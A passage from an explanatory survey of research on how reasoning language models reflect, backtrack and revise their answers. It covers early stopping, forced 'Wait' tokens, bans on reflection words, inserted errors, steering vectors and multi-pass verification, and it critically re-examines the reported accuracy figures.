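They also conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, which is true of reflection's share of the trace but not of the number of tokens. R1-0528 used 49% of its tokens for reflection on MATH500 and 23% on AIME 2025. Six of the eight models also gave more candidate answers on MATH500 than on either AIME exam. But all eight used more reflection tokens on AIME than on MATH500. Reflection is a smaller share of the AIME traces because the models take so long to reach a first answer.

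### Stopping at the first answer

If most reflection only repeats the answer, a model could save tokens by stopping earlier. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. They trained a much smaller model to detect candidate answers in each sentence as Qwen3-8B wrote it. When the smaller model found one, they ended the reasoning and had Qwen3-8B write its final response.

| Test | First answer correct, from the trace analysis | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Accuracy with the full trace | Tokens saved by stopping |
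|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28.4% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% |

The first two columns of percentages should be about equal, since both measure the accuracy of the first answer. On the AIME exams, stopping at the first answer scored three to four percentage points lower than the trace analysis predicts. The detector may have mistaken some intermediate results for answers and stopped the model too soon, although the gap is only about one problem in thirty.

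On Olympiad Bench and MATH500, stopping did better than predicted. This supports the suspicion about answer forms, because a model can put its answer in the required form when it writes its final response, without more reasoning. If that is the explanation, going back raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 3 points on each test, rather than the 7.6 and 5.2 points in the trace analysis. Alternatively, the detector may have missed some first answers and let the model continue.

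Kang and colleagues then added a second small model that uses only the problem to predict whether reflection is likely to correct an answer. If so, Qwen3-8B continues to its third candidate answer. With both small models, Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy on average. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MATH500 but 5.0 on AIME 2025, so the average understates the loss on hard problems. Adjusting how readily the system stopped could save 12.0% of tokens with a loss of one point, or 40.7% with a loss of about eight.

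### When going back pays off

Whether going back raises accuracy depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $c$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. After going back, the model still has $a(1-c)$ of its correct answers and has gained $(1-a)r$ new ones. Subtracting the original accuracy gives

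$$\text{change in accuracy} = a(1-c) + (1-a)r - a = (1-a)r - ac$$

Going back therefore helps only if $(1-a)r > ac$, or equivalently

$$\frac{r}{c} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its correct ones. If 80 of its 100 first answers are correct, it fixes four and spoils four, so its accuracy doesn't change. At the same rates, its accuracy would rise by 7.5 points if 50 first answers were correct and fall by 3.75 points if 95 were.

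The more accurate a model already is, the more correct answers it can spoil by going back and the fewer wrong ones it can repair. At 90% accuracy, going back raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than nine times the share of correct answers it spoils. At 95%, the ratio must be more than nineteen. In practice, these rates would also change with accuracy, because the problems a strong model still gets wrong tend to be the hardest and may be harder to repair.

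A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even if it changes many answers, because corrections and new errors offset each other. R1-0528 went from 85.8% to 86.2% on AIME 2025. It could have made that gain by correcting 3% of its wrong answers and spoiling none of its right ones, or by correcting 10% of its wrong answers and spoiling 1.2% of its right ones.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labeled the steps of reasoning traces and found that checks after an answer seldom led to a real revision. In most checks, the model looked back over its work for errors (*self-monitoring*). In fewer, it worked out what had caused an error or changed strategy. When prompted to reflect more thoroughly, the models corrected 43 of 62 answers that they had previously failed to fix, but this high rate doesn't show how often they correct answers without such prompting.

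The prompt led to corrections in 43 of 62 answers (69%), but all 62 were wrong at the start, so the test couldn't measure how often the same prompt would spoil a correct answer. At that repair rate, the prompt would lower the overall accuracy of a model that starts at 90% if it spoiled more than about 8% of correct answers. Some of the 43 might also have come out correct on any second attempt. The labeling model agreed well with experts overall but less well on rare kinds of reflection, including working out the cause of an error, so it may have missed some of the deeper checks.

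### A model trained to check its drafts

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that going back corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, then a separate reflection on whether that reasoning was reliable, and then a final answer. The training rewarded the model for judging its draft answer correctly, and for responding "I don't know" when all sixteen of its attempts at a question had failed.

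In one example, a store with 120 apples sells a third in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. For the afternoon sales, the draft subtracts a quarter of the original 120, which leaves 50 apples. In its reflection, the model corrects this to a quarter of the remaining 80 and changes the answer to 60.

The trained model answered 3,220 questions from four tests. In 19 cases, there was no readable draft answer, and none of these led to a final answer. The other 3,201 turned out as follows:

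| Draft | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,399 | 22 | 33 | 2,454 |
| Wrong | 82 | 455 | 210 | 747 |

The "no answer" column is mostly "I don't know", with a few unusable outputs. The effect of going back depends on how we count the 33 correct drafts that ended there:

| | Correct drafts without a final answer ignored | Correct drafts without a final answer counted as spoiled |
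|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts correct ($a$) | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Repair rate ($r$) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Spoil rate ($c$) | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Ratio needed to break even | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Actual ratio ($r/c$) | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| Net gain | 60 answers (1.9 points) | 27 answers (0.8 points) |

A correct answer that the model had but didn't give should count as spoiled when measuring accuracy. Going back still helped, but less than half as much as the paper's repair and spoil rates suggest. At these rates, it would lower accuracy once more than about 83% of drafts were correct. But the model also withheld 210 wrong answers, which could matter more than accuracy if a wrong answer is worse than none.

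These results don't show much about hard mathematics. Only the 500 questions from MATH500 are competition problems. The rest come from GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need common sense) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science). Unlike ordinary reasoning models, the model was also trained specifically to judge its drafts.

Even with that training, the model was much better at doubting a wrong draft than at fixing it. On each of the four tests, it endorsed at most 15% of its wrong drafts when reflecting on them. Yet 455 of the 747 wrong drafts (61%) led to a wrong final answer, so in more than 300 cases the model did not endorse its draft but still answered incorrectly. Huang and colleagues give a simple example in which the model has to solve $x^2-4=0$ and finds both 2 and −2, but records only 2. It notes in its reflection that this is wrong because there are two roots,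 and then answers 2.

More rounds of reflection made the results worse. Huang and colleagues trained versions of a model with one, two and three rounds of reflection and correction and tested them on GSM8K. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and then 77.9%, mostly because the model more often declined to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer also fell, from 90.6% to 88.1%.

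### Is the first solution the best?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") and argue that later solutions often do harm. They used language models to find the errors in a trace and link each one to the earlier error that probably led to it. The linked errors form trees, each starting from one original mistake. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions had 6.9 trees on average, while its later solutions had 8.1, and the later trees were also larger.

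These counts are surprisingly high. With about seven errors per tree, a typical first solution would contain nearly fifty errors, yet Qwen3-8B solved about 61% of the problems. Either most of these errors were harmless or the labeling was too strict.

The paper's main evidence compares the correctness of first and later solutions on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For the 7B distilled version of R1 on AIME 2025, the breakdown was:

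- 18.3% went from correct to wrong.
- 77.4% stayed wrong.
- 4.3% went from wrong to correct.

The first figure reached 21.2% for another model on GPQA-Diamond. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as the probability that later solutions mislead a model whose first solution was correct. But the percentages leave out every case where both solutions were correct. Those cases belong in the denominator of the spoil rate, so we can't calculate that rate from these figures alone.

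The breakdown includes all the cases where the first solution was wrong, so we can calculate the repair rate. For this model it is $4.3/(77.4+4.3)$, or 5.3%. Across the five models in the comparison, it ranges from about 5% to 8% on AIME 2025 and from 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that going back corrects few wrong answers on hard problems.

The evidence for harm is weaker. The 7B model's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was 43.3%. If every trace had a later solution and the model always used that solution's answer as its final one, the breakdown would imply that 51.6% of first solutions were correct, so dropping the later solutions should raise accuracy by about eight percentage points.

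Jiang and colleagues interrupted a model regularly, asked for its answer with four different prompts, and stopped the reasoning once the responses agreed. Accuracy went from 43.3% to 43.2%. Across seven models and five tests, stopping early changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and often saved 40% or more of the tokens. The later solutions therefore mostly wasted tokens, but they don't seem to have lowered accuracy.

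Dropping later solutions did help when Jiang and colleagues combined it with another technique, which steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution. On AIME 2025, stopping early then added between 0.7 and 4.3 points to the other technique's score alone. Going back plausibly does more harm after a better first solution, since there are more correct answers to spoil. But the precise figures are doubtful. The paper describes three runs on each of the thirty problems, which makes a single attempt worth 1.1 points. Measuring changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points on AIME would take many more runs.

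### Reversals in a model that reasons without words

In a different kind of model, runs that changed their answer were *more* accurate than those that didn't. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Instead, it passes its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop after any pass and read the answer it would give.

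Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and recorded its preferred answer after each of thirty passes. They counted a reversal if the model preferred one option for at least three passes in a row, later preferred another for at least three, and ended on the new one. For example, on a question about how starfish are classified, Huginn first settled on "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm", which is correct.

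Reversals occurred in 32% of runs, and 52% of them ended on the correct answer. Cui and Ye report that runs with a reversal had "34% higher accuracy" than the others. They don't say whether this is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points, but it's probably relative. If 52% of the runs with reversals were correct, a gap of 34 points would put the others at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative difference would put the others at about 39%.

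This doesn't show that reversing raised accuracy. Huginn often started with the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question, and a run that started there could succeed only by changing its answer. But the runs weren't matched by question, so those with reversals may have involved questions Huginn was better at.

The results also don't show how often Huginn abandoned a correct answer, so we can't calculate the spoil rate. Cui and Ye report that Huginn abandoned the wrong option most similar to the question in 72% of reversals, the next most similar in 22%, and the least similar in 6%. These add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer or, more likely, the percentages leave out those reversals.

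Huginn's early preferences also aren't much like the candidate answers in a written trace. A model like R1 usually works through a whole solution before it states an answer, so it has already had many chances to drop a bad first guess. Huginn's reversals may be closer to the changes R1 makes before its first answer.

### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' counts leave out those earlier changes. The omission could be large, since reasoning models in Lee and colleagues' annotated traces checked their work in the middle of a solution about three times as often as they checked a complete answer.

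One way to study these returns is to estimate the model's chance of success at different points in a trace. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) did this for the 7B distilled version of R1 on AIME 2025. The researchers cut traces about every 1,000 tokens and at each "wait", then had the model produce 100 final answers from each cut. The share of these answers that are correct is the *pass rate*.

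The pass rate generally rose in traces that ended correctly, with occasional drops, while in traces that ended wrong it stayed low and fluctuated. The rise isn't evidence that the returns helped, because traces selected for ending correctly will tend to show a rising pass rate anyway. But the drops do show that even a successful trace can contain stretches that make success less likely.

Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that corrections work better before the first answer. They inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to tell it that it had made an error near the start. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, and in 32.4% it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty reasoning. When the prompt came during a later solution, the model made only a superficial correction in 64.2% of cases and refused to make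 any correction in 31.1%, so it fixed the error in fewer than 5%.

Part of this difference may be due to distance, since a later solution comes long after an error near the start of the trace. By then the model has also reached an answer, and each step that relied on the error makes it harder to undo.

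## What happens when a model is made to go back more, or less?

Forcing a model to go back more often has produced small gains at best, and forcing it many times can lower accuracy. Stopping a model from writing words like "wait" shortens its traces and lowers large models' accuracy only slightly, though some smaller models lose much more. These experiments change different things, so together they don't show that returns are mostly useless. Forcing adds returns where the model would otherwise have stopped, and a model barred from writing certain words can still check its work.

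### Adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop

A reasoning model ends its trace with a special token and then writes its final answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to extend the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with traces from a Google Gemini model. When the trained model, s1-32B, was about to write the end token, they added "Wait" instead and let it continue. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after the added "Wait", counts again and gets three.

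Blocking the end token raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains had flattened out by the sixth time, and blocking the token too often could send the model into a loop.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the choice of word mattered, blocking the end token twice in each case:

| Text added each time | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
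| Normal trace, not extended | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

They conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. When they compared two training sets on the same thirty problems, a difference of that size had a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +20 points. The MATH500 results are a little more informative. The model solved 14 fewer of the 500 problems when it was forced to continue without any added word, and adding "Wait" only restored the original score.

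### What happens after many repetitions

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeated the procedure on three distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. The 1.5B model normally used 385 tokens on a GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. With added "Waits", its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at 15,980.

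The model therefore lost at least 14% of the answers it would have got right by stopping normally, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Some of these losses may have come from traces getting stuck in a loop, which happens easily with this model, rather than from the model rejecting correct answers.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are an illusion. In their explanation, extra reasoning makes the model's answers more varied, so they hit the right answer more often by luck. They illustrate this with a model in which answers lie along a line. The answers follow one bell curve and the reward follows another. If $d$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves and $S$ is the sum of their variances, the average reward is

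$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2S)}}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}$$

More varied answers increase $S$, and the average reward is highest when $S=d^2$. If the typical answer is far from the target, more variety raises the average reward until $S$ reaches $d^2$. It lowers the reward if the typical answer is already close.

The model doesn't fit mathematics well, although its curve has the right shape. An answer of 719 gets no credit if the correct answer is 720, and random variation is unlikely to hit the exact number. A language model that reaches 720 on its second try has probably done some useful reasoning.

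The supporting measurements are also hard to interpret. Ghosal and colleagues report that the entropy of the 1.5B model's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose to 3.0 on MATH500 while accuracy fell to 78.3%. Even if they measured entropy in bits, a model with that accuracy would need more than a thousand different wrong answers per question to reach 3.0, so the figure probably also includes differences in wording.

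The practical advice to split a token budget across separate attempts is better supported. On GSM8K, using a budget of 16,000 tokens for one long trace lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 12 points. Using the same budget for separate attempts and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by about 10 points.

### How much of the gain came from cutting traces short?

The graphs in *s1* show accuracy rising steadily as the model uses more tokens, but they combine two procedures. Muennighoff and colleagues got the higher token counts by adding "Wait" to extend traces, and the lower ones by cutting traces off at a maximum length and making the model answer from its reasoning so far.

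*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines the two procedures separately on AIME 2024 and attributes most of the rise in accuracy to cutting the reasoning short. Accuracy rose with the length limit in all four models where Wu could enforce one, including two that had no training on long reasoning traces. This part of the curve shows that a model does badly if it has to answer before finishing its solution, but not that going back helps once the solution is finished.

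Extending the traces had much less effect. In s1-32B's published outputs, accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. Even when the number of correct answers stayed the same, the model could solve different problems. It got one problem right only after the first "Wait" and another only after the second.

Wu then tested four other models with three runs each, discarding one failed run of DeepSeek-V3:

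| Model | First answer correct | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged after the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B, equals three attempts out of 90. The distilled R1 model, the only one of the four that normally writes long reasoning traces, changed its answer in one of 90 attempts after the first "Wait". In more than half of its attempts, it responded to the second "Wait" by repeating its response to the first word for word.

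For these four models, Wu added "Wait" to the finished output and sent the whole conversation back. This is closer to asking a model to go over a finished solution again than to extending its trace. Most answers still stayed the same, as they did with s1-32B.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes *verbose* overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from *harmful* overthinking, which makes the result less correct. Most of the overthinking Wu observed was verbose, and later improvements often canceled out the few harmful changes.

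### Why a forced return seldom helps

By the time a model tries to end its trace, it has usually settled on an answer. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this is a bad moment to look for corrections. It checked a model's current answer at several points in a trace, then let the model continue for another 256 tokens. The table shows how often a wrong answer became correct:

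| Recent answers that matched the current wrong one | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 31.3% | 27.9% |
| All | 10.3% | 5.4% |

Difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since a model that can't solve a problem may keep giving the same wrong answer. And 256 tokens may be too few to find a new method. Whatever the reason, a "Wait" added at the end of a trace will mostly fall in the second row, or after an answer that is already correct.

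Going back should help more when a model has stopped too early, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) has some evidence for this. It added "Wait" when a 9-billion-parameter model finished in under 1,024 tokens or gave no answer in the required form. One version of the model had learned from repeated solutions, and further training then made it stop too soon. Adding "Wait" recovered 41% of this version's extra loss of accuracy after one kind of further training, but only 6.5% after another. It lowered the accuracy of the undamaged versions by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and by 9.3 points in one case.

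### Banning the words

The opposite intervention is to stop the model from writing "wait" at all. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Setting a token's score to a very large negative number makes its probability practically zero, and the other tokens' probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose the next token would be "Wait" with probability 60%, "Let" with 20% and "So" with 20%. Banning "Wait" this way raises "Let" and "So" to 50% each. The model might then write "Let me make sure" and do the same check it would have done after "Wait".

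Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They built their list from the words that appeared most often in QwQ-32B's traces. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "verify", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

| Model | Test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy with the ban | Change in tokens |
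|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in three, with an average change of +0.3 points. Traces became shorter in every case, but most of the cuts were smaller than the 27% to 51% reported in the paper's abstract. The largest cuts were in the traces of a model that answers questions about images.

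The scoring may have favored the ban. Wang and colleagues counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong. If the ban let some long traces finish within the limit, any extra correct answers could have hidden a loss on other problems.

The ban did much more harm to the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models were distilled, whereas Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger losses to this difference, arguing that a distilled model depends more on the form of the traces it copied. But the distilled models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could explain the result equally well. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten traces, also warns that banning every reflection word can disrupt reasoning.

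### Does the checking stop when the words do?

Wang and colleagues found that the ban doesn't stop the model from checking its work. In one example from Qwen3-32B, the model normally works through essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still discards a false solution and checks its answer against both original equations, but does each only once.

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) tested this more systematically on the 1.5B and 7B distilled versions of R1. It banned a longer list of words, including "I", "we" and "let", and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each response still contained any checking. For the 7B model on GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained checking still did. In one response without the banned words, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding",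 then rereads the problem and changes its answer.

They also tried asking the model in the prompt to avoid the words and use formal language. This worked badly as a ban, and on one test the model wrote "wait" *more* often. But on GSM8K, it did stop much of the 7B model's checking:

| 7B model on GSM8K | Checking, according to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Common | 91.2% |
| Words banned | Almost always remained | 89.5% |
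| Model asked to avoid the words | Often disappeared | 87.7% |

Accuracy fell most where checking disappeared, as we would expect if some of the checks were useful. But the evidence is weak, because the instruction also changed the model's style, and banning randomly chosen words such as "near" and "large" lowered accuracy to 88.8%. So some of the loss from any ban probably comes from awkward wording rather than missing checks.

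Yu and colleagues' AIME results are harder to interpret. The ban raised the 7B model's accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% and lowered the 1.5B model's from 15.1% to 10.1%. But they stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and many AIME traces are longer than that, so a method that shortens traces has an advantage even if it makes the reasoning worse.

The judge may also have made mistakes. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, asked two language models to label revisions in traces from before and after reinforcement learning. One model's labels showed revisions becoming less common, while human experts' labels showed them becoming more common. The test was small (60 sentences) and used different judges, but it shows how unreliable such labels can be.

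Newer models may also use fewer of the words that a ban removes. Kou and colleagues counted 3.03 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in Qwen3-14B but 0.91 in the more recent Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 96.4% of MATH500.

### Giving the model a mistake to find

When researchers add "Wait" to an ordinary trace, the answer is often already correct. Another approach is to put something wrong in the trace and see whether the model recovers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with distilled versions of R1 from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding. They started the model's trace with one of four kinds of text and let it continue:

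- *Uninformative* text rambles without mentioning anything specific to the question.
- *Irrelevant* text works on a completely different question.
- *Misdirecting* text solves a slightly altered version of the question.
- *Incorrect* text works on the right question but reaches a wrong answer.

The models could usually recognize the first three kinds as unhelpful when asked directly, but were much worse at recovering when the same text appeared as the start of their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value.

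Larger models did worse than smaller ones after a short piece of irrelevant text, the first tenth of a trace about another question. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. The pattern also appeared in two other families of models, so it probably isn't due to how DeepSeek trained the distilled versions.

Yang and colleagues read thirty of the 70B model's failures on these short insertions. In 28, the model carried on with the wrong question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider something, but it was checking details of its work on the wrong question, without going back to what the user had asked. Counting returns would therefore make these traces look more careful than they were.

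Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text, far more than s1-32B gained from "Wait". The difference makes sense because every one of these traces contained a serious mistake, so going back could fix many answers and spoil few. Even so, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved when starting from scratch. For the other kinds of text, the gain was only 2 to 13 points.

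The effect of size depends on the kind of mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 language models and found that larger models coped much better with errors in the mathematics, while small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy. This is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found. Knowing more mathematics can help a model spot a wrong calculation, but to escape an irrelevant passage it has to stop following the text, which larger models may follow more closely.

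Yang and colleagues' results may also be close to a worst case because they placed the text at the very start. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), an 8B distilled R1 model scored 65.5% when the distraction came at the start of its trace, 81.5% when it came a fifth of the way through and 93.0% when it came four-fifths of the way through, after the model had already done much of the work on the right question. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changes in the style of the inserted text, as well as errors in it, made it harder for models to recover.

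### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

Kou and colleagues measured how well "wait" tracks real mistakes. They gave OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, either the start of a correct solution or the same text with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| Version of OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
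|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Training made the model better at detecting errors, but also more likely to raise false alarms. If 5% of the points in a trace followed an error (an invented figure), the trained model would write "wait" in response to an error at $0.05 \times 73.7\% \approx 3.7\%$ of all points, and without an error at $0.95 \times 25.4\% \approx 24.1\%$. Only about one "wait" in eight would then follow a real mistake. This could explain how a ban can remove many returns with little harm, even if returning is a useful response to errors.

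A model can also get past an error without acknowledging it in the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into GSM8K solutions and found that R1 models openly corrected them in fewer than 6% of cases. But in 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the error remained in the trace. The model may have corrected the error internally, or it may have ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing its answer, which is feasible for school word problems. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500.

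These experiments give better evidence that going back can repair a mistake than forcing a "Wait" does, or than Feng and colleagues' deletion of failed branches. They still differ from ordinary reasoning, because the researchers chose the mistake instead of letting the model make its own.

### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also make checking more or less likely without touching the words. They collect a model's hidden states while it is backtracking and while it is doing something else, average each group, and subtract. The result is a *steering vector* $v$, which they add to the hidden state $h$ as the model writes:

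$$v = \bar h_{\text{backtracking}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model backtrack more, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it backtrack less. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tested this with distilled R1 models on 50 new tasks, and backtracking changed in the expected direction.

This shows that researchers can control backtracking, but not whether more or less of it improves the answers. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". It found this measure acceptable when checked against the judgments of people and GPT-4o, but a vector that mainly changed how often the model used those words would also score well.

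The vector can also contain more than backtracking. *Reflection Steering* (2026) points out that passages with and without reflection also differ in their content, their position and the length of the trace. Subtracting a simple average could therefore weaken useful reasoning along with the checks. The paper's method, designed to separate reflection from these other differences, used 16.9% fewer reasoning tokens on average across six combinations of model and task. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH500, it saved 21.8% of tokens and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. Much of the checking there was evidently unnecessary, as expected on a test where reasoning models usually get the answer right the first time. Harder problems, with more wrong first answers to repair, would be a better test of what the model loses when it checks less.

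## Does going over a whole solution again in a new pass work better?

Reviewing a whole solution in a new pass can work better on olympiad proofs, where systems that criticize and revise finished solutions in separate rounds have reached gold-medal scores. Those systems also write many drafts or check each one repeatedly, so revision accounts for only part of their success. On problems with short numerical answers, making several fresh attempts and taking a majority vote has usually worked at least as well with similar compute.

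### How a round works

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a typical procedure, in which the same model plays every role:

1. A solver writes a solution, with instructions that put rigor ahead of reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. A verifier checks the result step by step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
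4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

A new pass can start from just the problem and the finished solution, without the earlier failed attempts that remain in context when a model goes back to a step within a single trace. The model can still copy a mistake from the finished solution.

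The verifier also has its own instructions, which forbid it to fix any errors it finds. The process stops according to a fixed rule, whereas inside a trace the model determines when to stop checking.

Each call also gets a new token budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Some of the benefit of a second pass may therefore come from the extra tokens.

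### The early evidence was negative

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On GSM8K, accuracy fell for all four models:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
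| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The wording of the review prompt affected the result. After one review, GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points when the prompt asked it to report "any serious problems", but only 0.5 points (one question in 200) when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model tried again only when its answer was wrong, so it never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% under this setup.

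These models came before the reasoning models of 2025, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. But Huang, Chen and colleagues also compared methods using the same number of responses, which later work often doesn't do. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticized each other's answers, using nine responses per question, they scored 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

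### Revising compared with starting afresh

Reasoning models show the same pattern on harder problems. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-14B, a distilled R1 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash revise their AIME 2025 solutions for up to eight rounds. Taking a majority vote over the same number of independent solutions worked better. Simply asking a model to answer again also worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

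Taking a vote over the revised solutions didn't close the gap, so the vote wasn't the main reason for it. The longer input wasn't the main reason either, because Gemini's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% when the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem.

The most likely cause is that revised solutions are too similar to the ones before them. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the triples $(a,b,c)$ of integers from 1 to $3^6$ for which $a^3+b^3+c^3$ is a multiple of $3^7$, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In its seventh solution, Qwen3-14B wrongly assumed that the sums are spread evenly over all remainders on division by $3^7$, which gives $3^{18}/3^7 = 3^{11}$ triples and an answer of 147 instead of the correct 735. Its eighth solution repeated the argument almost word for word.

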